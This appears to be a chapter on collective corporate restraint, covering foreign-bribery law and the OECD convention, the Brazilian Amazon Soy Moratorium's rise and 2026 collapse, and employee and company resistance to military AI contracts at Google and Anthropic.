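The pressure to outlaw foreign bribery came mostly from regulators, reporters and a few senators, not from a mass campaign like the one against the slave trade. It grew because one company after another confessed. President Jimmy Carter signed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act on 19 December 1977. Koehler (2012), in *The Story of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*, calls it the first law in the world to govern how a country's companies deal with foreign officials in foreign markets.

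The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA)* divides the Act into three parts. Companies must keep accurate books, those registered with the SEC must maintain proper accounting controls, and American companies may not bribe foreign officials. As the Sunlight Foundation's *Influence Abroad* (2016) explains, a payment breaks the ban if its purpose is to win or keep business by getting an official to misuse his position. The ban covers anything of value, including payments made through a middleman. The accounting rules have led to more prosecutions than the ban, probably because false books are easier to prove than the purpose of a payment in another country. The Act did not punish the officials who took the bribes.

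### What American companies lost

Several competing countries, including Germany and France, allowed foreign bribery and let companies deduct the bribes from their taxable income. At a tax rate of 50 percent, a deductible bribe of $1 million cost the company $500,000, and its government in effect paid the rest.

American companies complained that they had to compete "with one hand tied behind their backs", in the words of Euromoney's *Anti-corruption law goes global*. The complaint was hard to check because a company that loses a contract seldom learns exactly why, and it has a reason to blame a law it dislikes.

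The economist James Hines looked for the loss in business statistics instead of asking companies. In *Forbidden Payment*, he found that four separate indicators of American business activity in countries where bribery was common all fell sharply after 1977. He concluded that the Act had weakened American companies' competitive position without making bribery much less important. In other words, competitors that still paid bribes took much of the business that American companies lost. The size of the loss is less certain than its direction, because other events, such as the debt crises that hit many poor countries in the 1980s, could also have reduced American business there.

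Prosecutions under the Act were rare for its first two decades, so if American companies did give up this much business, most did so out of caution.

Congress debated changes to the Act for years, but business increasingly pressed the government to bind foreign competitors too. Repeal would have required legislators to vote to legalize bribery soon after the Lockheed scandal, and companies would have had to start paying bribes again to win back contracts. Binding competitors to the same rule could recover much of the lost business without either step. In the payoff example at the start, American companies had already lost the 60 to rivals, so binding those rivals was now in their interest.

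The Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988 softened the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 for business by adding two defences, one for reasonable expenses such as paying for an official to visit a factory. It also directed the president to negotiate with America's main trading partners for similar laws.

### The convention of 1997

The United States had tried and failed to get an agreement through the United Nations in the 1970s. Under the 1988 law, American diplomats turned to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members were mostly rich exporting countries. Their task was easier there because a fairly small group of governments could bind most of the companies that American businesses worried about.

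European governments still had little reason to give up an advantage. The OECD began with nonbinding recommendations, one against foreign bribery in 1994 and one against tax deductions for bribes in 1996.

Corruption scandals in Europe, largely involving domestic politicians, meanwhile made it embarrassing for governments to keep subsidising the bribery of foreign ones. In Italy, the "clean hands" investigations that began in Milan in 1992 destroyed the parties that had governed for decades. In France, magistrates were investigating the oil company Elf.

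Peter Eigen, a former World Bank official, founded the campaign group Transparency International in Berlin in 1993. It worked with companies to oppose bribery, and it persuaded leading German executives to tell their government that they would accept a ban if their competitors faced one too. This weakened the argument that a ban would betray national industry.

In 1997 the United States and 33 other countries signed the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, as Politicsweb's *How the US outlaws bribery in foreign lands* describes. The convention took effect in 1999 and requires each member to make it a crime to offer, promise or give an advantage to a foreign official in order to obtain business, with penalties severe enough to deter bribery.

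The convention's main tool is *peer review*, in which members examine one another. It has no trade ban like the Montreal Protocol's and no fund to pay for compliance. Reviewers visit the country, interview investigators and officials, and publish numbered recommendations to which its government must respond. Early rounds focused on whether the country had passed an adequate law, and later rounds on whether it enforced that law. The OECD's *Working Group on Bribery* runs the reviews and meets four times a year in Paris.

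The penalty for a poor review is mostly embarrassment. At the March 2025 meeting, for example, the OECD (2025) recorded its regret that Denmark had sent its follow-up reports late. Denmark apologised, and the group invited the Danish ambassador to the next meeting. Embarrassment can move a government that cares about its standing, but it puts very little pressure on a reluctant one.

Many treaty members passed laws against foreign bribery but did not use them. Acorn and Allen (2021), in *Transnational Legal Spillover?*, count only ten countries besides the United States, out of 33, that had completed a single case by the end of 2008. A foreign bribery case is expensive, the evidence is usually abroad, and the defendant may be a large employer at home. Even under the treaty, a government can help its companies win contracts by not prosecuting them while other governments prosecute theirs.

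### Prosecuting the rivals' companies

The United States could also prosecute its competitors' companies directly. The 1977 Act covered foreign companies with shares listed on an American exchange, so a German or French company that listed there to attract American investors could be prosecuted for foreign bribery. In 1998 Congress amended the Act to match the convention and extended it to foreign companies that do anything to further a bribe while on American territory.

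Brewster (2020) argues that the convention made large-scale enforcement possible. Prosecuting only American companies would have put them at a further disadvantage, while prosecuting foreign ones before 1997 would have looked like imposing American morals on countries that had never agreed to them. Once the convention was in force, prosecutors could prosecute both.

US authorities collected most of the largest settlements under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act from foreign companies. *The International Consequences of US Anti-Bribery Law* (Farrell, 2012) cites a list of the ten biggest, which totalled nearly $3.2 billion. Only one of the ten companies, KBR, was American. The others included Siemens and Daimler of Germany, Alcatel-Lucent of France and JGC of Japan. By 2020 foreign companies had paid seven of the ten largest penalties, so the burden of the Act no longer fell mainly on American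 companies.

In 2008 Germany and the United States announced parallel settlements with Siemens. An OECD report summarised by anticor.world (2026) treats this as the start of coordinated settlements in foreign bribery cases. The report analyses 31 such settlements up to March 2026. Germany had already completed its first foreign bribery case in 2005.

In *The Long Arm of the Law*, Kaczmarek and Newman (2011) tested whether American cases push other countries to enforce their own bribery laws. Their main examples were Germany and Britain, which began enforcing theirs only after American authorities opened cases against Daimler and British Aerospace. They suggest three ways an American case could have this effect. It warns other companies in the country that they could be punished, helps local prosecutors get money and support, and gives opposition politicians something to attack.

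Their data covered the original OECD members of the convention from 1998 to 2008. For each country and year, they recorded whether American authorities had acted against a defendant from that country and whether the country had brought a foreign bribery case of its own. They stopped following a country after its first case. With other country characteristics held constant, an earlier American case multiplied a country's odds of bringing its first case by about 21.

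This figure compares odds rather than probabilities, so the common paraphrase "twenty times more likely" is not quite accurate. If a country had a 2 percent chance of bringing its first case in a given year, its odds would be 1 to 49. Odds 21 times as high would be 21 to 49, or a 30 percent chance. That is fifteen times the original chance, which would still be a very large effect.

Acorn and Allen repeated the test with official OECD records through 2018. They also followed countries after their first case, because a country that has changed its habits should keep prosecuting. Hungary, for example, completed more than two dozen actions, but all came from one investigation, while Finland completed new ones almost every year. Finally, they controlled for how much each country exports to places with high corruption. If a country's companies do a lot of business in such places, both American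 and local prosecutors will have more bribery to find, even if neither influences the other.

| Test | Effect on a first case at home | Effect on later cases |
|---|---|---|
| Kaczmarek and Newman | × 21 | Not tested |
| Acorn and Allen, same method, newer data | × 4.5 | Not tested |
| With later cases included | × 2.9 | × 1.8, could be chance |
| With exposure to corruption added | × 1.6, could be chance | × 1.2, could be chance |

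The last row makes a twentyfold effect very hard to believe, but it does not rule out a smaller one. The sample has only 29 countries, and the margin of error around the 1.6 runs from roughly half to more than four times the original rate. In the published version, Acorn and Allen (2024) also found no evidence of a lasting increase in enforcement. Most plausibly, American pressure led some countries to bring a case sooner but seldom got them to enforce the law regularly.

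Foreign competitors had reason to be careful about bribery, because American prosecutors could fine them even if their own governments did nothing. The threat of fines restrained these companies for as long as the United States was willing to prosecute them.

The convention worked less well on companies from countries outside it, such as China. In Vietnam, after members stepped up enforcement in 2010, bribery by companies from member countries fell sharply and bribery by companies from other countries rose about as much. *“Leakage” in international regulatory regimes* (Chapman, Jensen and colleagues, 2021) uses a formal model to show how the fall can cause the rise. When some bidders stop paying bribes, a bribe becomes more valuable to those who can still pay one. Newer competitors could therefore take over some of the bribery that the convention had barred older ones from.

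### The pause of February 2025

On 10 February 2025, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14209* (2025) stopped new investigations and enforcement actions under the 1977 Act for 180 days, unless the Attorney General allowed an exception. It also required new guidelines for later cases and a review of every existing one. The administration argued that enforcement against Americans for "routine business practices in other nations" harmed competitiveness and therefore national security.

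The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Restores American Competitiveness and Security in FCPA Enforcement* (2025) says the FCPA bars American companies from practices that are common among their international competitors, which is nearly the same complaint those companies made in the 1970s. It cites an average of 36 enforcement actions a year over the previous decade and 26 in 2024 as evidence of the burden. These counts are a poor measure of what American companies lost, because they include actions against foreign companies, some of which compete with American ones. The complaint still had some basis, since many convention members hardly enforced their laws and China had not joined.

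Transparency International (2025) wrote to the OECD group on 19 February, expressing deep concern. The following month, other members told the United States they were worried about what the order meant for the convention. The group asked for more information but could not make American prosecutors act.

The Justice Department ended the pause early by issuing new guidelines on 9 June. As Miller & Chevalier's *Department of Justice Issues New Guidelines to Restart FCPA Enforcement* explains, prosecutors must give priority to bribery that helps drug cartels, threatens national security, or deprives identifiable American companies of a fair chance to compete. They should focus on substantial bribes and concealment, and leave conduct that does not affect American interests to other countries.

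The guidelines do not exempt American companies, and officials insist that a defendant's nationality is irrelevant. But a French company that bribes its way past an American competitor probably harms an identifiable American, while an American company that bribes its way past a French competitor may not. A formally neutral rule could therefore be enforced mostly against foreign companies. Miller & Chevalier, a law firm that advises companies on such cases, warns that other countries could see this as a breach of American treaty obligations. It would also end the equal treatment of American companies and their rivals, which Brewster thinks made the prosecutions acceptable abroad.

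### Enforcement after the pause

Britain, France and Switzerland responded before the guidelines came out. On 20 March 2025 their prosecutors set up a joint taskforce to plan strategy, propose cooperation on cases and invite other countries' agencies to join, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *International Anti-Corruption Prosecutorial Taskforce* (2025). The founding statement does not mention the United States. The Swiss Government's *UK, France and Switzerland announce new alliance to tackle bribery and corruption* (2025) says that all three can prosecute bribery committed abroad if it has a link to their country. An American company with business in London could therefore face a British case over a bribe that American prosecutors ignore, much as European companies once faced American cases.

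American enforcement has continued at a much lower level. Mondaq's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026) counts three corporate actions by the Justice Department in 2025 and none by the SEC. McBride's *The State Of FCPA Enforcement* found one corporate action for 2026 on the department's list, last updated in July. In that case, Scoular agreed to pay more than $10 million because its customs brokers had bribed Mexican officials. Some of the money had reached people with links to cartels, though Scoular's staff did not know it. The White House's figure of 26 for 2024 is broader than these counts, so the fall is less steep than it looks, but it is certainly large.

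Prosecutors also continue to charge individuals. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports that a former sales manager of BizJet, an aircraft maintenance company, pleaded guilty that month. WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the Justice Department announced its first case under a newer law against foreign officials who demand bribes. The 1977 Act does not cover those officials, and the newer law fits the new priorities well because it targets foreigners.

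A law can still deter when the government enforces it less, because governments change. Foreign bribery remains a crime, and the time limit for bringing charges runs well past the end of Trump's term. Suppose a bribe would earn a company 10 and a conviction would cost it 40. If the chance of conviction is 30 percent, the expected penalty is 12 and the bribe does not pay. If the present government will not prosecute, and there is an even chance that the next one will pursue such cases as before, the chance of conviction falls to 15 percent and the expected penalty to 6, so the bribe pays. A further 10 percent chance of conviction in Europe would raise the expected penalty to 10, which would cancel the company's gain.

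The real probabilities are unknown, and it is too early to say whether American companies are bribing more. In *A Year Later*, a critical assessment, former American official Nephew (2026) judges that the pause, staff cuts and the reversal of sanctions have weakened enforcement and American leadership. Carrier and Carothers (2026), in *The Startling Reversal of U.S. Global Anti-Corruption Policy*, agree about the damage but see some resilience at home and abroad.

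The restraint was fragile because it was easy to withdraw. Hutt lost his attempt to end Britain's campaign against the slave trade because he needed a majority in the Commons, whereas Trump needed only his own signature, since Congress had written the bribery ban into law but left the decision to prosecute to the executive. He also didn't have to wait for another country to leave the convention or cheat. No one had power over the United States comparable to the power it had used to bind its own companies and then their rivals.

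The convention remains useful without American leadership because it left 46 countries with laws against foreign bribery. European prosecutors can now use these laws against anyone with a link to their territory. Mondaq reports that in 2026 Britain reached its first negotiated settlement of this kind in several years and the European Union adopted a new anti-corruption directive. Kozlov (2026), in *Obstacles to Europe’s Emerging Role in Global Anti-Corruption Enforcement*, sees a European commitment to uphold the rules even without the United States, though this will not be easy to carry out.

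Europe's record is the main reason for doubt. Acorn and Allen reported in 2021 that eight of the convention's original members had never completed a case, and five of those were in the European Union. The International Bar Association's *Designing Phase 5 of the OECD anti-bribery monitoring cycle* notes that the system had always been based on the assumption that one member would lead. The OECD group is now redesigning its reviews without that assumption. Better reviews may help, but the countries that enforced least under American pressure are unlikely to enforce more now that it is gone.

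## How grain traders agreed to stop buying soy from cleared Amazon land

In July 2006 the companies that bought about 90 percent of the soy grown in the Brazilian Amazon agreed not to buy it from newly cleared land. No treaty or law required this. The main competitors made the promise together, so none had to fear losing much business to the others. The agreement lasted almost twenty years. It collapsed in January 2026, when Brazil's largest soy-growing state took tax benefits away from companies that followed it.

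### From the farm to the restaurant

The Amazon lost more than 27,000 square kilometres of forest in the year 2003–04. Cattle ranching caused most of the clearing, but soy was spreading quickly.

Few people in Europe knew they were buying Amazon soy, because most of it reached them as meat. A farmer sold beans to a trading company, which stored and shipped them abroad. Feed makers turned the beans into meal for chickens, and restaurants and supermarkets sold the chickens. This chain had thousands of farmers at one end and millions of customers at the other, but only a few traders in between. The traders also lent farmers money, so a farmer they refused to deal with could lose both his buyer and his credit.

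Brazilian social movements began the campaign. On May Day 2004 they demonstrated at a new grain terminal in Santarém owned by Cargill, the largest American grain trader, according to Mongabay's *Amazon Soy Moratorium* (2017). Greenpeace joined them, and in 2006 it published *Eating up the Amazon*, which linked Cargill and two other American traders, Bunge and ADM, to the clearing of millions of hectares. The report also accused supermarkets and fast-food chains that sold meat raised on the soy. Its best-known target was McDonald's, which had a famous brand to protect and could easily specify the source of its chicken feed.

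McDonald's and European retailers then pressed the traders to change. This resembled the boomerang pattern, except that the campaigners went abroad to reach companies instead of a government. Pressure from these customers was more useful than a boycott of one trader would have been, because it applied to every trader that wanted to sell to them.

### Why the traders promised together

Two trade associations, one for soy processors (ABIOVE) and one for grain exporters, announced the ban on behalf of their members. It was at first meant to last two years and became known as the Amazon Soy Moratorium.

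Suppose a farmer has 1,000 hectares of old fields and 100 hectares of newly cleared land. If one trader refuses the soy from the new land, the farmer can take his whole crop to a competitor. The trader then also loses the soy from the old fields, ten times the amount it refused, and the forest is no better off. If traders with 90 percent of the market refuse, the farmer has to sell the soy from his new land to one of the few remaining buyers, who may have no silo nearby and can offer him less. The joint promise protected each trader from losing business to the others and made clearing forest less profitable.

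The traders gave up little by making this promise, because farmers could grow soy on old cattle pasture. Rausch, Reis and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* that 9.7 to 15 million hectares had been cleared before the cut-off date. Soy production in the Amazon rose from 4.9 million tonnes in 2006 to 17.2 million in 2019. The traders could sell soy from old pasture at once and at the same price, whereas DuPont had to develop a substitute for CFCs and hope that governments would create a market for it.

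### The cut-off date and the list of farms

The traders refused soy from any Amazon land cleared after 24 July 2006. They later moved the date to 22 July 2008 to match Brazil's revised forest law, in effect forgiving two years of clearing. Rausch and colleagues oppose a proposal to move the date again, to 2020, because farmers could hope for another pardon.

A working group of traders, campaign groups and government agencies ran the system. Each year it compared satellite maps of soy fields with government maps of deforestation. The monitoring covered municipalities with more than 5,000 hectares of soy, which together had 98 percent of the soy area in 2018/19, according to Rausch's case study *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium*. The group examined clearings larger than 25 hectares, identified their owners from a public register of rural properties, and put farms that broke the rule on a list.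 Traders had to check the list before buying, and independent auditors reviewed their suppliers every year.

The rule applied only to the field where the soy grew, so a farmer could plant soy on land that was already cleared, cut down forest elsewhere on the same property for cattle, and still sell his soy to the traders. Small clearings also escaped notice.

The parties renewed the agreement every year or two until 2016, when they extended it indefinitely.

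### How much forest the agreement saved

*Brazil's Soy Moratorium* (Gibbs, Rausch and colleagues, 2015) compared maps of new soy fields with maps of earlier forest. In the two years before the agreement, nearly 30 percent of new soy in the Amazon replaced forest directly. By 2014 the share had fallen to about 1 percent, although the soy area had grown by 1.3 million hectares.

The fall in this share shows that farmers stopped planting soy on freshly cleared forest, but not how much forest the agreement saved. The government was cracking down on illegal clearing in the same years. Soy growers could also buy pasture from ranchers who then cleared forest further away, so deforestation could continue even as the share fell.

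Gibbs and colleagues also found that 627 soy farms in Mato Grosso, the main soy state, had illegally cleared forest during the agreement, while traders had excluded only 115 farms for violating it. They concluded that farmers were about five times as likely to break the law as the agreement. This comparison overstates how well the agreement worked, because the law covers the whole farm and the agreement covered only the soy fields.

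Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, tried to separate the agreement's effect from other changes at the time. Using satellite records for points on a two-kilometre grid, they simultaneously compared clearing before and after 2006, in the Amazon forest and the neighbouring Cerrado savanna, where the agreement did not apply, and on land suited and unsuited to soy. All the points in the main test lay within one administrative region, so many of the same government policies applied to them. If the agreement worked, clearing should have fallen most on good soy land in the Amazon.

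| Comparison | Change in yearly clearing after 2006, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Good soy land, Amazon relative to Cerrado | −0.70 |
| Poor soy land, Amazon relative to Cerrado | −0.13, could be chance |
| Effect of the agreement, from the full model | −0.66, give or take 0.32 |

Subtracting the second row from the first gives 0.57. The full model, which makes all the comparisons together, gives 0.66. Over ten years, this amounts to about 18,000 square kilometres of forest saved, plus or minus 9,000, or 35 percent less clearing on good soy land than there would otherwise have been.

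Heilmayr and colleagues credit the agreement with a quarter of the decline in deforestation on good soy land in the Amazon between 2002 and 2016. News reports often use a larger number. Associated Press' *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land could spur* (2026), for example, cites a 69 percent fall in deforestation between 2009 and 2022 in the municipalities monitored under the agreement, but that figure includes the effects of fines, new reserves and every other policy.

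Even this quarter depended on the government. Heilmayr and colleagues found no clear effect where the working group did not monitor soy and owners had not registered their land. Registration without the agreement had no clear effect either. Where there was both monitoring and registration, yearly clearing fell by about 1.5 percentage points. The traders' refusal to buy was a penalty that farmers cared about, but applying it required the state's satellite data and property records.

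Gibbs and Rausch worked on all three of these studies, so the studies do not independently confirm each other. A Brazilian competition institute concluded that the agreement had not reduced deforestation, in a study that a farm lobby submitted to the Supreme Court. Specialists interviewed in Repórter Brasil's *Estudo opõe ruralistas e ambientalistas no STF* (2026) found flaws in the institute's method. The case that the agreement reduced deforestation is much stronger than the case that it had no effect, though the margin of error allows a reduction of anywhere from 9,000 to 27,000 square kilometres.

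### Clearing in the Cerrado

The Cerrado, the savanna south and east of the rainforest, has already lost about half its natural vegetation. Between 2007 and 2013, 11 to 23 percent of each year's new soy there replaced native vegetation. In the eastern Cerrado, the newest farming area, the share was nearly 40 percent. The law also lets landowners clear much more of the Cerrado than of the Amazon.

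Soy companies may have moved some of their expansion to the Cerrado because of the agreement. If so, the agreement prevented less clearing than Heilmayr and colleagues estimate. They compared the Amazon with the Cerrado, so a field that moved between them would reduce clearing in one and raise it in the other, and their estimate would count it twice. To check for this, they looked at the parts of the Cerrado closest to the Amazon, where they expected displaced farmers to go first, and found that clearing had not risen relative to more distant parts. They also did not find that ranchers displaced by soy were clearing more forest nearby.

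These tests can't rule out displacement to more distant places, or to other countries through the world price of soy. Rausch and colleagues now accept that there is evidence of some displacement to the Cerrado and elsewhere, but still regard the agreement as the most effective voluntary supply-chain policy ever tried. High clearing in the Cerrado does not by itself prove displacement, since soy would have spread there anyway.

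Campaigners wanted the traders to extend the promise to the Cerrado. In *Expanding the soy moratorium to Brazil's Cerrado*, Soterroni, Ramos and colleagues estimated that this would save 3.6 million hectares of native vegetation by 2050 and reduce Brazil's soy area by only about 2 percent. But individual company promises covered less than half of the Cerrado's soy exports, while the joint promise had covered 90 percent in the Amazon. A trader acting alone in the Cerrado faced the risk that the joint promise had removed in the Amazon.

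### The farmers' objections

Brazilian law requires landowners in the Amazon forest to preserve 80 percent of their property but lets them clear the rest. The traders refused soy from newly cleared land even when the clearing was legal. The soy growers' association, Aprosoja, saw this as a few mostly foreign companies rewriting Brazilian law without a vote and without compensating those who lost by it. Aprosoja also says that small and medium producers suffered most. Large landowners are more likely to have land cleared earlier that they can expand on.

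Rausch and colleagues reply that the losses were small. Most clearing after 2008 was illegal. Only about 739,000 hectares of good soy land had been legally cleared since then, mostly on properties that don't grow soy. Existing soy farms have just 60,000 hectares of forest left that they could legally clear, less than 1 percent of the Amazon's soy area. Average prices paid to farmers were no lower in markets covered by the agreement than in nearby markets that weren't.

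Staff of Greenpeace and WWF helped write the study, and WWF helped fund it. Both organizations belonged to the working group and took part in the court case. The study's figures are also less reassuring than they seem. An average price doesn't measure the loss of a farmer who cannot sell the soy from his new field at all. The study also counts 9.1 million hectares of forest on private property that is suitable for soy and that owners could legally clear. The agreement protected this forest by making the land less valuable, and neither the traders nor their customers compensated the owners for that loss. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, set up a fund to pay poorer countries for switching away from ozone-depleting chemicals.

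The farmers had little influence over European restaurants, but a great deal over Brazilian legislators.

### The competition case

In 2024 the agriculture committee of Brazil's lower house complained about the agreement to CADE, the competition authority. Swissinfo's *Sustainable soy* reports that the committee's president was a cattle rancher and that all its leaders belonged to the farming bloc. CADE took up the argument that competing companies had jointly set their terms for buying soy, as a buyers' cartel ordinarily does.

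In August 2025 CADE ordered the working group to stop its audits, stop publishing reports and take its documents offline. Without the shared list, traders could no longer be sure that their competitors were refusing the same farms. In November the Supreme Court judge Flávio Dino suspended this case and all related lawsuits until the full court could decide. One of the suits sought more than 1 billion reais in damages in Mato Grosso.

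The promise worked because the traders acted together, but acting together also exposed them to competition law. A trader that refuses the soy alone breaks no competition law, but it risks losing its suppliers to competitors. If the traders refuse it together, they avoid that risk but may look like a cartel. AI companies could face the same problem if they agreed to slow down. The usual test is whether such an agreement serves its stated purpose or merely lets companies pay suppliers less. The evidence on prices helps the traders on this test, even if it doesn't answer the farmers' complaint.

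### The tax law and the traders' withdrawal

Mato Grosso acted more directly, through a 2024 state law that denied tax benefits and grants of public land to companies that joined agreements restricting farming more than Brazilian law does. Dino at first suspended the law but later allowed its tax rule to take effect on 1 January 2026. Rondônia, Tocantins and Maranhão passed similar laws.

Estimates of the tax incentives the traders stood to lose differ widely. The president of the state's soy growers told the Associated Press that companies in the agreement received about 4 billion reais a year. A preliminary audit found at least 4.7 billion from 2019 to 2024, or about 0.8 billion (some $145 million) a year, according to Veja's *STF julga regra que tirou tradings com R$ 4,7 bilhões da Moratória*. Bunge received the most over those six years, 1.56 billion, followed by ADM with 1.31 billion.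 The audit is more reliable because it counts benefits company by company, though it may be incomplete.

On 5 January ABIOVE announced it was leaving the agreement, and the largest traders left too. ABIOVE said individual companies could stay if they gave up the tax benefits. By July no company was still listed as a signatory, according to Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026). A company that stayed would have paid more tax than its competitors and lost suppliers to them, so once the largest traders left, the same reasoning that had kept everyone in the agreement gave the remaining companies a reason to leave.

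The timing suggests that the tax law very likely caused the withdrawal. It is less clear why customers could not prevent it. Most of the companies still have their own policies against deforestation, so a European supermarket could tell itself that little had changed. China, which had not led the 2006 pressure, had become the largest buyer of Brazilian soy. Rausch and colleagues expect separate company policies to work less well than a joint one, because farmers can sell soy from older farmland to strict buyers and soy from newly cleared land to the others.

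On 12 August 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the state laws, with only its president, Edson Fachin, dissenting, according to TNOnline's *STF valida leis que punem signatárias da moratória da soja*. Dino reasoned that companies remained free to buy as they liked and that a state was free to set conditions for its tax benefits. The court also held that the agreement was constitutional and ended the cartel case and the lawsuits. Three judges dissented on this point, and one of them, Dias Toffoli, said he considered the agreement a cartel but that CADE should decide.

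Under the ruling, traders could make a joint promise, but states could still make it expensive. ABIOVE welcomed the ruling but spoke of the agreement in the past tense (Sá Pessoa, 2026, *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy*). The Mato Grosso growers promised to fight any new agreement that had the same restrictions.

Foreign pressure against the state laws has begun, though for commercial reasons. In June the US Trade Representative cited the Mato Grosso law when it found that Brazil had an unfair trade advantage that justified a 25 percent tariff. The tariff would apply to Brazilian exporters generally, including many who had no part in passing the law.

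### Deforestation since the withdrawal

Deforestation has not risen so far. From August 2025 to July 2026, the Amazon lost 3,335 square kilometres of forest, 42 percent less than in the previous year and the least since records began in 1988. In Mato Grosso, deforestation fell 47 percent, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Inpe*. Aprosoja had cited an earlier fall in satellite alerts as a reason to doubt that ending the agreement would do much harm.

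These figures are still weak evidence about the agreement, because it was formally in force for five of the twelve months and a farmer who decides to clear forest needs time to do it. The government had also strengthened enforcement. Sampi's *Amazônia e cerrado têm menor desmatamento já registrado* (2026) reports 76,000 inspections over four years, 11.8 billion reais in fines, and restrictions on farm credit for people who clear forest.

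Rausch and colleagues predict that the end of the agreement will lead to 1.4 million hectares of extra clearing over ten years, an average of 1,400 square kilometres a year, with a margin of error of about half that. Yearly clearing has just fallen by about 2,400 square kilometres, so the other causes of that decline could easily hide an increase of this size. The prediction is also uncertain because it applies the effect measured in 2006–2016 to a period with different prices and policies. A market analyst quoted in DW's *Brazil's Soy Industry Gives Deforestation a Green Light* expects 150,000 more hectares of soy in Mato Grosso but no dramatic jump in deforestation.

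The agreement may have mattered most under President Jair Bolsonaro, from 2019 to 2022, when the government was least willing to protect the forest. Deforestation rose by about 60 percent, but farmers planted very little new soy on cleared forest because the traders still refused to buy it. Brazil's Congress is now considering a bill to limit the use of satellite images in enforcement. If it passes, or if a future government stops imposing fines, farmers who clear forest for soy will have much less to fear from the state or their buyers.

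## How employees and customers have pressed AI companies over military work

The soy traders gave up business together, so none lost much to the others. In 2018 Google gave up a Pentagon contract on its own after its employees objected, and other companies took over the work. In 2026 another AI company, Anthropic, refused to drop two limits on how the American military could use its models. Rivals again took its place, and the government also shut Anthropic out of defence work.

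### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. Discover's *Google Decides Not to Renew a Military AI Contract* describes how Google's software detected people and objects in the footage. Castelino's *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018) notes that the results could help the military aim drone strikes.

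Google signed an 18-month contract in September 2017. Internal emails leaked the next year put its initial value at about $15 million, with hopes that it would grow to as much as $250 million a year. According to Fortune (2018), the contract was also part of a push by Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, into a government market that Amazon and Microsoft dominated.

In spring 2018, Google employees told the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in a letter that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel Maven and to promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018) reported more than 3,100 signatures in early April, including those of dozens of senior engineers. The total later passed 4,000, and about a dozen employees resigned. Software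 Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter* reports that more than a thousand AI researchers outside the company signed a letter supporting the employees.

On 1 June Greene told her staff that Google would finish the contract in March 2019 and not seek another. The Intercept (2018) reported that the company had not promised to refuse other military AI work. Google then published a set of principles for its AI work, in which it ruled out building weapons and any surveillance tools that would breach international norms. This was less than the employees had asked for, because Google could still sell other services to the military.

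The employees had leverage mainly because they were worth far more to Google than Maven was. If replacing a skilled AI engineer cost $1 million, fifteen resignations would cost as much as the initial contract's total revenue. The outside researchers' letter added to the threat because Google might want to hire them. Google also lost little by leaving, because it earned almost all its money elsewhere and the government did not retaliate.

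### Who took over the work

Palantir, which builds data-analysis software for governments, became the main supplier of the Maven system. The Pentagon capped its contract at $480 million in 2024 and raised the cap to about $1.3 billion a year later. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* describes Maven today as a platform for battlefield analysis and decision-making, including helping to identify targets. The American military and NATO's operational command use it. On 27 November 2026 Poland signed a five-year deal for the system worth about $300 million.

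Google's withdrawal may have slowed Maven for a while, though nobody seems to have measured this. It did not stop the programme, which is now much larger than the one the employees objected to. Other contractors seem to have filled Google's place almost completely, so its withdrawal probably did little to reduce the total harm.

Google removed its pledge on weapons from its public principles in February 2025, less than seven years after making it, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. By then other AI companies were selling to the military and the 2018 protest was long over. No law, contract or agreement with competitors held Google to the pledge, so it could withdraw it without anyone else's consent.

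### The case for staying

Many people thought Google was wrong to leave Project Maven. Robert Work, who had set it up as deputy defence secretary, complained that Google would not help its own military while it ran an AI centre in China. Jeff Bezos, then head of Amazon, argued that the country would be in trouble if big technology companies refused to work with the Pentagon. Amazon was competing for the same business, so Bezos had a commercial interest, but the argument doesn't depend on his motives. If AI helps an army to defend a democracy, or to tell a fighter from a civilian, then withholding it also harms people. The slave trade had no comparable defence, which is one reason military AI divides people who agree about the other cases.

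Critics also argue that a company loses its influence over how the military uses the tools if it gives up military work. They say the work goes to a supplier with fewer scruples, and the engineers who worried most about errors are no longer there to catch them.

Maven's later growth weakens both the first argument and the employees' case. If Palantir could replace Google, Google's departure neither did much lasting damage to national defence nor prevented much harm. It is harder to judge from Maven whether a company that stays keeps its influence, but Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives some evidence.

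### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. But Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, or alter or shut down a model once the military had it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

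In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous killing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI can do, and that Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

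The condition that McDonald's and the European supermarkets set for soy traders protected any trader who wanted to stop. Hegseth's order also set a condition for suppliers, but it meant that an AI company with limits would lose the business to any competitor without them.

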